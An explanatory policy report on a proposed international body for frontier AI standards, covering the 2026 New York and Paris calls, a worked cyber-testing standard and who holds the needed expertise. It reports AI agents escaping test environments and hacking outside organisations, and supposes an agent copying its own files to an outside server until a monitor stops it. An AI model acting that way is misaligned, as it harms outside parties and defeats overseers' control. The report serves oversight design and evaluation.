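# Private-Sector Expertise and International AI Safety Standards

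## What would a new international AI body do, and what would its experts need to know?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers, the companies that train them, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission asked the member states of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards for such models and enable their verification. The institution, which does not exist yet, would need staff who can judge whether a model is dangerous, whether it was tested well and whether a company's precautions work. Many of the people who know how to judge these things are employed by the developers. How the institution could use their knowledge without letting the companies make its judgements depends first on what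 it would do.

### The September call

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that the initiative responded to worries that people from AI companies had voiced, according to Anews in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Governments were therefore acting partly on the industry's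 own account of the danger, and no international body could check it.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, makes three requests. Its signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

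That last phrase covers three different jobs. Setting standards takes people who know what a good test looks like. Verification takes access to the models, and people who can either run the tests or tell whether somebody else ran them properly. It is unclear from the verb "enable" which of the two the institution would do. Convening states also takes technical expertise, because somebody has to establish that a model has crossed a threshold before the states meet, and governments that dislike the finding will dispute how it was measured.

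Twenty-two leaders signed at launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of countries rose from 20 to 21 by the next day. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the launch list. The American absence is the most serious for a body that needs access, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American companies. It was also deliberate. On 23 September, at the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*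 (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes China as taking the opposite position at the same meeting.

The call has no legal force. It does not create an agency, set thresholds or require anyone to test anything; governments would have to negotiate all of that, as Hindustan Times points out. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has welcomed the call.

Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inside the UN, but that he wanted to keep the options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of its link to the UN. DCNews, which relayed the interview in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, also reported that Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the matter, since both forums are more focused than the UN.

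The IAEA, which dates from 1957, is an attractive model because its inspectors have a standing technical presence where states handle nuclear material. This gives countries with no nuclear programme an assurance they could never produce alone. Accascina (2026), in the opinion piece *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, wants the same arrangement for the places that produce frontier AI. A *Foreign Affairs* analysis, which Digi24 summarised in *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, offers two reasons for doubt. Inspectors can track and count nuclear material, whereas people can copy, transfer and adapt a model. Governments also built nuclear weapons under their own strict control, whereas private companies with commercial motives build most AI. This second difference could make staffing harder, because a nuclear inspectorate can recruit experts from state programmes, and the proposed institution may find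 no equivalent pool in government.

Other proposals are narrower or could take effect sooner. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for models with strong cyber capability and keep a registry of serious security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has been discussing an "international technology stability council", according to a passing mention in a Russian trade-press article, *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He told reporters that the EU and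 the US government could already hold developers liable under European legislation and laws against hacking (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He may well be right about the delay, but his alternative would still need experts, because a prosecutor or regulator would have to know what careful testing involves to show that a developer tested a model negligently.

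### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, seven weeks after the New York launch, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants in Paris and by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The meeting ended with companies and states putting their names to a declaration, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The French presidency presented it as the first text to combine company commitments with a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The declaration cites earlier safety commitments that developers signed at the 2024 summit in Seoul.

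The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose full text is also available from the Government of the Netherlands, commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework includes shared technical standards and pays particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and to loss of control. Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to keep mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories commit to sharing warnings of serious incidents.

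The companies agreed to weaker wording on outside testing than the 22 leaders had written in September. The September text includes mandatory testing and "sufficient access" for evaluators. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A developer that already lets a government institute test some of its models under a voluntary agreement could probably keep this promise without changing anything. Elsewhere in the declaration, the signatories make a firmer commitment to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. The effect of that commitment depends on whether a national authority has such a standard.

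The Paris signatories did not take up the idea of a new institution either. They mention the September call as groundwork. They agree to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incident reports would help and what its scope could be, which is much less than a body that sets standards.

Published lists of the signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands names nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Japan's Sakana AI. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, gives the same totals. The nine states on the Dutch list are France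 and the eight countries whose leaders attended the meeting, according to the Élysée. The Dutch ministry may therefore have counted participants as signatories, but this is a guess.

The United States sent its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but did not sign the declaration, and neither did China, Google or Meta. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc observed that it contains no shared risk limits. Libnanews, in *International security of the AI* (2026), found neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime in the Élysée's communiqué. The text supports these criticisms, since it contains no deadlines, numbers or penalties.

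The next steps were mostly statements of intent. Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and said he would put AI high on the agenda of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Sanae Takaichi, the Prime Minister of Japan, supported technical exchange on risk assessment but insisted that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, Libnanews reported.

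### Who does part of the job already

A new institution could build on several "existing mechanisms". AI safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI. Two of them, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers. The institutes run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the Paris signatories want to use to make results comparable between countries. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence but makes no rules. Guterres has invited people from the frontier laboratories and the safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work, according to Elbalad News, in *إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي المتقدمة*.

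The general standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write voluntary standards by consensus among national members. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, covers the management system an organisation should have for its AI work. An auditor can use it to check that a company has a process for assessing risk, but it contains no test for whether a particular model can hack into a bank's computer systems.

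Accascina argued in July that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and the autumn's developments have not changed that. National institutes can do some of this work, but only on terms that others set. TVN24 reported in *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* that the US administration lifted a block in October on sharing American models with UK AISI, which gave the institute early access for safety tests. One of the world's most experienced public testers had therefore depended on a foreign government's permission as well as the companies' goodwill, and an international body would start from a weaker position.

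### A worked example: testing cyber capability before release

A safety standard is a written specification of what a developer must test, document or control, and of what counts as meeting it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Most safety standards for frontier models would contain evaluations, and the difficulty lies in the details. Suppose the proposed institution wrote a standard on cyber capability. A simple version, with invented numbers, might run like this:

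1. **Threshold.** Special duties apply to any model that can take over a simulated company network without human help, starting from one infected laptop, in 5 percent or more of its attempts.
2. **Test tasks.** The evaluation uses ten such networks. Professional security testers have solved each of them, and the institution keeps the designs secret.
3. **Elicitation effort.** Evaluators work with a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, with the best tools available and a fixed budget of computing power per attempt.
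4. **Pass criterion.** The model passes if the results put its success rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence.
5. **Required safeguards.** A developer may release a model that does not pass only with misuse filters, identity checks on customers and protection against theft, and only after independent attackers have tried and failed to get round them.
6. **Re-test rule.** The developer repeats the evaluation after further training, after a major new tool, and in any case every twelve months.

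Setting the **threshold** requires more knowledge of attackers than of AI. Drafters need to know how often skilled intruders succeed, which steps stop unskilled ones, and how much extra damage defenders could absorb. Security agencies and commercial security firms have much of this knowledge, some of it classified. Drafters don't need access to any model, but they would want to know roughly how capable current models are, or they might set a threshold that every model crosses or that none does. The choice is also partly political, because it determines how much risk the public bears, and experience in training models doesn't give anyone a special claim to decide that.

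Writing **test tasks** is a job for penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems. They can build realistic networks and say how long a human would need for each task. But if something close to a task was in the model's training data, the model may score well from memory, and usually only the developer can search that data. The evaluators also have to keep the model inside the test. The July attack on Hugging Face began when agents left their test environment, and the 400 scientists responded by asking for air-gapping, which means cutting a model off from outside networks. Evaluators who reach a model through the developer's online interface cannot do this, so for a fully isolated test they need either a copy of the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) on their own machines or a secure room on the developer's premises.

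**Elicitation** is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through tools, prompts or further training. Outside evaluators depend on the developer most for this work. They can test a version of the model without refusals only if the developer makes one or lets them do so. The developer's engineers also know which tools the model was trained to use, how it fails on long tasks and what helps it recover. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and find hard to write down, so a manual will not transfer all of it. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Evaluators who get a success rate of 2 percent from a model that could reach 10 percent with better elicitation will pass a model that should have failed, and their own data may not reveal the mistake. Attackers, meanwhile, have months after the release to find what the evaluators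 missed in a few weeks.

The **pass criterion** looks like the most technical clause, and it is the one where outsiders need the least help, because the statistics are public. If a model fails in all of *n* independent attempts, the 95 percent upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The bound drops below 5 percent at *n* = 59, so the shortest route to a pass is 59 attempts without a single success. (Attempts on the same ten networks are not really independent, so a careful statistician would ask for more.)

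A model whose true success rate is 2 percent, well under the line, has about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 59 attempts (1 − 0.98^59), so it would usually miss the quick pass. Its developer could fairly complain that the test fails acceptable models, and ask for more attempts or a gentler rule. A security expert could reply that an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87). Both calculations are correct, but the two disagree about how many attempts a real attacker would get before somebody noticed, and the institution needs data about real networks to settle that. It also needs the complete logs and control over the number of attempts, so that nobody can stop the test when the results happen to suit them.

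For the **required safeguards**, the institution needs people who are good at breaking them, and access to both the bare model and the system customers will use, filters included. It also needs to see how the developer guards the weights. Some of the figures it needs are commercial secrets, such as how many honest customers a filter blocks, since a developer will cite these when it says that a stricter filter is impossible. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a separate problem because filters on the developer's servers don't apply to copies on other people's machines, and users can remove learned refusals with a technique called abliteration. The Paris signatories acknowledge this risk and want to address it without losing the benefits of open models, but the declaration gives no method for doing so. The drafters of clause 5 would need either a method or a rule that some models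 stay closed.

The **re-test rule** means the institution would have to keep working with developers after its first visit. Developers alter their models often, and someone has to decide which changes matter. A small change in training can leave a model's cyber skill unchanged, while a new tool can raise it without any training. The people who made the change are the ones who can tell in advance, so the institution would need either a continuous record of changes and staff able to read it, or the right to visit and test unannounced. The example standard would also take effect too late if it applied only at release, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Covering internal use would require access to models that the developer has not announced and may never sell.

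The developers' advantage varies from clause to clause. Outsiders could write the threshold and the pass criterion largely on their own and build most of the tasks. They would struggle to judge elicitation, safeguards and changes to the model without deep access or people who have done this work inside a frontier company.

Bringing in those people raises the problem of conflict of interest, meaning a private interest that could improperly influence, or reasonably appear to influence, a person's or body's judgement. Suppose the institution asks an engineer on leave from the developer whether the evaluators have drawn out the model's full capabilities. She may be the person best qualified to answer. If she says yes, the score stays low and the release goes ahead, which benefits her if she owns shares in the company. Even if she answers honestly, she has a conflict of interest, because her shares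 could reasonably appear to influence her judgement. An engineer from a rival company would have the opposite interest and would probably know the model less well.

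## How much of the needed expertise do private companies hold?

The expertise on frontier AI that is often attributed to a handful of companies includes at least five things: skilled people, computing power, access to unreleased models, records of incidents and near misses, and tacit knowledge of how to train models and draw out their abilities. The developers control some of these almost completely and have only a modest share of others. The proposed institution could rent computing power as soon as it had a budget, but funding alone would not entitle it to examine a company's unreleased models.

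Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (*Science*, 2023) that industry had come to dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, and that this was giving it more influence over publications, leading models and the benchmarks used to compare them. Since then, companies' share of model-building has grown further, but their share of the most cited research has dropped and more new PhDs have stayed in universities.

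### Skilled people

The best recent figures are for new PhDs and come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Of the people who completed an AI doctorate in the United States or Canada in 2024, 62.75 percent (288 people) went into industry, 31.59 percent (145) into academia and 1.96 percent (nine) into government.

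Among graduates who went into one of these three sectors, industry's share fell from 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024. The number hired by companies barely changed, from 280 to 288, but the total grew by 80, and universities took 66 of the extra graduates. (Stanford HAI writes in one of its highlights that industry's share stayed flat, but only the number did.) Stanford HAI argues that the trend challenges the story of a brain drain from academia. It does weaken that story, but companies still hire about twice as many new PhDs as universities do, and these figures don't include professors who leave for developers mid-career.

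New PhDs are an imperfect stand-in for the people an international body would want. Many engineers at the developers have no doctorate, and many people with AI doctorates have never worked on safety. The figures also leave out Europe and Asia. However, 55 percent of those who earned doctorates in AI software fields at American universities in 2024 were not US residents, and Stanford HAI reports in its chapter on research that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017. An international body based outside the United States might therefore find more candidates willing to come.

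Nobody seems to have an authoritative count of safety researchers by employer. Olson (2026) roughly estimates, in the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most. The column criticizes the companies for spending far more on making their systems powerful, and its estimate depends heavily on who counts as working on safety. If the estimate is roughly right, the institution would be recruiting from a very small pool. If the companies employ 300 such people, for example, hiring 30 of them would strengthen the institution but take away a tenth of the staff who look for problems before anyone outside can.

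### Computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers were using for research, training and customer service in December 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

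| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other work, such as recommending posts or, at Google, serving cloud customers.

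The five developers' central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's more tentative *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that all AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 amounted to about 16 million H100-equivalents if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The developers' share would then be 38 percent or 51 percent, respectively. Epoch concluded that the five probably had less than half. Their share is likely to rise, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding capacity faster than the rest of the world.

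OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The private sector's share of capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025 in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. These datasets are incomplete, and Epoch AI cannot identify the owners of a significant minority of the world's AI chips.

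Two of the leading developers rent their computing capacity, and a public body could do the same. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its capacity averaged roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $18,000 each for the year, so a thousand would cost about $18 million. A small customer would pay more, and Epoch noted in May that hourly prices had risen by about 30 percent this year, but a group of governments could still afford it. A thousand chips is about 0.06 percent of what OpenAI had, which is far too few to train a frontier model but probably enough to run many tests at once. The public body would also need access to the models, and the rented chips could be useless if a developer kept its model on its own servers.

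### Unreleased models

Only the developer has access to an unreleased model until it grants access to others. No statistic measures how often developers do this, how early or on what terms. The closest substitute is a count of who builds the leading models. Stanford HAI uses Epoch's list of notable models, which Epoch's staff select by hand for reasons such as technical advances, historical significance or citations. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6 percent), companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one.

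OpenAI contributed 19 models to the list, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. These numbers are a poor guide to who is ahead, because a small specialised model counts as much as a flagship. The list also leaves out models that developers have trained but not disclosed. The companies' share of the models that matter most to a safety inspector is therefore probably even higher than 91.6 percent.

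Testers can't always inspect a released model. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API, which runs the model on the developer's machines and gives testers no access to its weights.

Governments can also block access, as Washington did to UK AISI until October. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that in June a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. Even an international body with a signed agreement from Anthropic could have lost access mid-test.

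### Incidents and near misses

Public counts of AI incidents are rising. A Fudan University commentary on the AI Index lists 233 documented safety incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2026, although the second figure almost certainly belongs to 2025, the last full year before the Index came out. The 55 percent increase could reflect more dangerous systems, wider use or more attentive reporting. To tell these apart, an analyst would need usage figures, which the developers have.

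Such counts depend on somebody noticing an event and making it public, so they will mostly leave out near misses. For example, an agent might try to copy its own files to an outside server during an internal test, until a monitoring program stops it. The developer would have a log of every step, including how close the attempt came to working, but nobody outside the company would have been harmed, so nobody outside would report it. If this happened in one test in ten thousand at one company and one in fifty at another, a standard-setter would badly want to know, but public records would look the same for both companies.

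The summer's attacks became public because they reached real organisations. Hugging Face could see only what the agents did to its own systems, while OpenAI had the records of what the agents did beforehand. The Paris signatories have promised to share warnings of serious incidents, but a developer could reasonably decide that an attempt its own monitors stopped wasn't serious.

Former employees remember some of these events and may be free to describe the general pattern. But they usually can't take the logs with them, and memory is a poor guide to how often something happened. Hiring people won't fill this gap, so the institution would need a reporting duty, or at least a confidential channel that companies have a reason to use.

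### Tacit knowledge

Nobody can measure tacit knowledge, so the closest proxy is how much developers publish of what they can write down. They publish less than they used to. In 2020, roughly as many notable models came with open training code as without it. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 80 came without their training code and four had fully open code, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training data size or training duration for several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

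Research papers follow a similar pattern. Industry produced 11.5 percent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 68.1 percent for academia and 12.4 percent for government. Among each year's hundred most cited AI papers, the number written solely by industry fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. That count understates industry's contribution because it excludes joint papers, and Google alone contributed to seven of the hundred in 2024. These figures cover all AI research, so they don't show who writes the safety papers.

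Ahmed and colleagues worried that industry had too much influence over published research. By publication counts, that influence has shrunk, but probably because companies have stopped publishing much of what they learn about their best models, rather than because expertise has spread. Outsiders then have to hire someone who worked on those models or rediscover the same things themselves.

A small team can rediscover a great deal of the frontier companies' expertise without their budgets, though not all of it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, built Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with about 32 billion weights, roughly a ninetieth of the size of xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI calls its results comparable on several benchmarks and credits careful selection of training data, a skill that people tend to think only the big companies have. "Comparable" is a little generous, since on a school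 mathematics competition that the report uses as an example, the closely related Olmo 3 scored 78.1 percent and Grok 4 scored 92.7.

Elicitation may be harder to learn from outside a developer. A team can practise on a small open model, but a technique that improves that model's performance may not work on a much larger one with different tools. The knowledge also goes out of date. An engineer who left a developer two years ago will know what kinds of mistakes testers make but may know very little about the current system.

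### The expertise outside the companies

Universities have by far the largest reserve of trained people outside industry. Stanford HAI reports that American and Canadian computing and information departments employed more than 6,600 academics in 2024–25. Only some of them work on AI, and few have probably tested an unreleased model. But they know how to design experiments and find flaws in other people's, and developing a safety standard requires both skills.

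Independent evaluators are closer to the frontier. METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has tested models from several developers. What such a group can learn depends on what developers show it. Critics also doubt how independent such evidence is. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN scientific panel warned about developers assessing their own systems, then relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Their examples include forecasts of growth in the length of tasks agents can complete, a measure best known from METR's work. The criticism seems too harsh if it equates an outside measurement with a company's own claim, but it is fair to ask who supplied the model, chose the conditions and paid for the test.

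Governments also gain experience through their AI safety institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan. The British institute already employed dozens of researchers at that time. Governments can therefore build such expertise, although some analysts worried even then that the institutes' closeness to industry might affect their impartiality.

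Open-weight models are the best evidence that outsiders can learn elicitation and safeguard testing, because anyone can practise on them. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release among the notable models of 2025. A university group can download such a model, train it further, strip out its refusals and measure what changes, without asking permission. The results carry over imperfectly to closed models, because customers use those with filters, monitoring and tools that don't come with downloaded weights.

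Chinese laboratories' results suggest that the expertise extends beyond a few American companies. China produced 30 notable models in 2025, and the United States produced 50. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points, according to Quartz's account of the AI Index, and the lead had changed hands several times in the previous year. Developers in both countries have released new models since, so the gap may have changed. An institution that recruited from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot would depend less on one country, but it would still depend on private industry, and the American and Chinese governments would distrust each other's experts.

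This evidence makes it hard to argue that private companies employ nearly all the people who could help. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that they hold nearly all the internal records and control nearly all access to the models. Even an outside expert with twenty years of experience needs a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

### Building models and judging risk

Most of the statistics above measure the ability to build AI, but the proposed institution would have to judge whether a model could cause serious harm, not build one. That judgment draws on fields in which developers have no special advantage.

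Judging whether a model would help an amateur produce a dangerous virus takes expertise beyond training models. A virologist has to identify which steps beginners fail at in a real laboratory. Someone who trains models may not notice that a fluent, detailed answer leaves out the one step that matters. A biosecurity specialist knows which materials are easy to buy and which purchases would raise suspicion. Governments keep some of this knowledge secret, so neither the developer nor most of the institution's staff could see it.

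Then somebody has to design the test. Suppose 20 volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for the task with the model's help and 20 attempt it with only a search engine. Four succeed in the first group and one in the second. Although the first group's success rate is four times as high, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time if the model made no difference (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.34). If the true rates were 20 and 5 percent, the trial would need about 75 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Without that calculation, a developer could report "no significant effect" from a trial that was too small to detect one. Any competent medical statistician would catch this mistake without knowing how the model works.

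Safety engineers also ask what happens when several safeguards fail for the same reason. If each of two filters misses one harmful request in a hundred, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss one in ten thousand. But if the developer trained both filters on the same examples, a request that gets past the first will probably get past the second, and the combined failure rate could be close to one in a hundred. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have dealt with problems like this for decades.

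Model-builders are still needed because they can catch poor elicitation, which neither the virologist nor the statistician is likely to notice. But builders are likely to miss the errors that the other two would catch. The institution needs a team that includes people who know the models without letting them outnumber everyone else, and a biologist on that team should be able to overrule an engineer on biology.

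The team's scarce resources are therefore mainly recent experience with frontier training and elicitation, and access and records that belong to the developers, rather than AI expertise in general. The team could get these by hiring people permanently, borrowing them through secondments (temporary postings in which a person keeps a job, or a right to return, at another organisation), asking for advice, or testing models jointly with the companies.

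| Resource | Who holds it now | Hiring | Lending of staff | Advice | Shared testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Companies employ most frontier model-builders; universities, governments and other industries employ many of the people who judge risk | Yes, if the terms attract them | Yes, for a limited time | Partly: the institution gets their opinions but not their working time | Partly: each side works with the other's staff for the length of the test |
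| Computing power | Large cloud companies own most of it; developers own or rent what they use | No, but the institution can rent it | No | No | Yes, if the developer runs the test on its own machines |
| Access to unreleased models | The developer, and anyone it lets in | No: recruits lose their access when they leave | No, unless the employer agrees to it separately | No | Yes, on terms the developer accepts |
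| Records of incidents and near misses | The developer; the public sees mainly what causes visible harm | Very little: former staff can describe patterns but can't bring the logs | Very little, for the same reason | Partly: companies can share general lessons | Partly: it produces records of the joint tests only |
| Tacit knowledge of training and elicitation | Mostly the developers' technical staff; some independent evaluators, safety institutes and open-model teams | Yes, but it goes out of date | Yes, and it is more current | Only a little | Yes, if outsiders do the work themselves and don't merely watch |

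## Can a public body hire and keep its own experts?

Hiring its own experts would give the proposed institution staff who work for nobody else. UK AISI is the best evidence that a public body can hire such people, since it has recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on government pay. But UK AISI is an office of one government, which could relax its own rules on pay and nationality, while an international body would have to persuade its member states to do the same.

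### How Britain recruited

The British government announced a taskforce on the most advanced models in April 2023, with about £100 million, and turned it into the institute that November, according to Araujo and colleagues. The taskforce was small at first, with 14 researchers by a minister's count in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The Stack reported that the institute's first job adverts offered £85,000 to £135,000, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. It questioned whether talk of "mission" would be enough to attract people from the private sector.

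The institute could offer such salaries because it doesn't use the civil service's usual pay framework for digital specialists. It pays an ordinary civil-service salary and adds a "technical allowance". The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed in September 2026, gives the current bands:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
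| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The base salary stops rising at level 6, and at level 7 the allowance makes up almost half the total. The government's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base, so at level 7 it is worth about £21,600 a year instead of the £42,000 it would be on the full amount.

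The AI Security Institute also loosened the rules on who can apply for technical jobs. According to its careers page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas, while non-technical applicants must meet the normal civil-service requirements. But some roles need a security clearance that usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, which would generally rule out an engineer arriving from San Francisco.

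The AI Security Institute now reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing capacity. If 100 technical staff were all at level 7, their pay and pensions would cost about £16.7 million, or a quarter of the annual funding. The institute could probably afford to pay its best people much more, but the harder problem is that £145,000 is already very high pay by civil-service standards.

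The UK's AI Security Institute has attracted two kinds of recruit. Some were already senior in the industry. Jade Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Others joined early in their careers, before working at a developer. Xander Davies, who helps lead the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard and turned down the option of a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report. He was 25 when the report appeared in May. Recruits of the second kind cost less and are probably easier for a new body to find, but they don't bring tacit knowledge of how a developer trains its models.

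Another AI unit in the same government had much more trouble hiring. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds software for the civil service, spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, and the responsible department blamed recruitment delays (Fudzilla, *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), citing the Financial Times). The two units do different work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay, but it does suggest that funding and a focus on AI aren't enough to fill posts. UK AISI could also offer early access to unreleased models, which hardly any other employer outside the AI companies can.

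### Who leaves, and where they go

UK AISI doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate, so the evidence is limited to publicly reported moves by senior people. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)). The founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within government, and Adam Beaumont, a former AI chief of the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). In August 2026 Henry de Zoete, a long-time government adviser, became the third director in three years (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). Jade Leung became vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

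Irving's departure is the most informative, because he explained both why he joined and why he left. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination was important and short of resources. In *Reflections on AISI*, written about two years after he started, he called the institute his favourite job so far and said he was leaving for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and found a non-profit research organisation. He didn't complain about money or go back to a developer. An office in California might have done more to keep him than higher pay.

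The careers of a handful of leaders don't show how many engineers leave each year or how many of them join the companies they used to test. The press rarely reports it when a level 4 engineer moves to Anthropic. The institute could fill this gap by publishing the numbers, and a new international body would be wise to do so from its first year.

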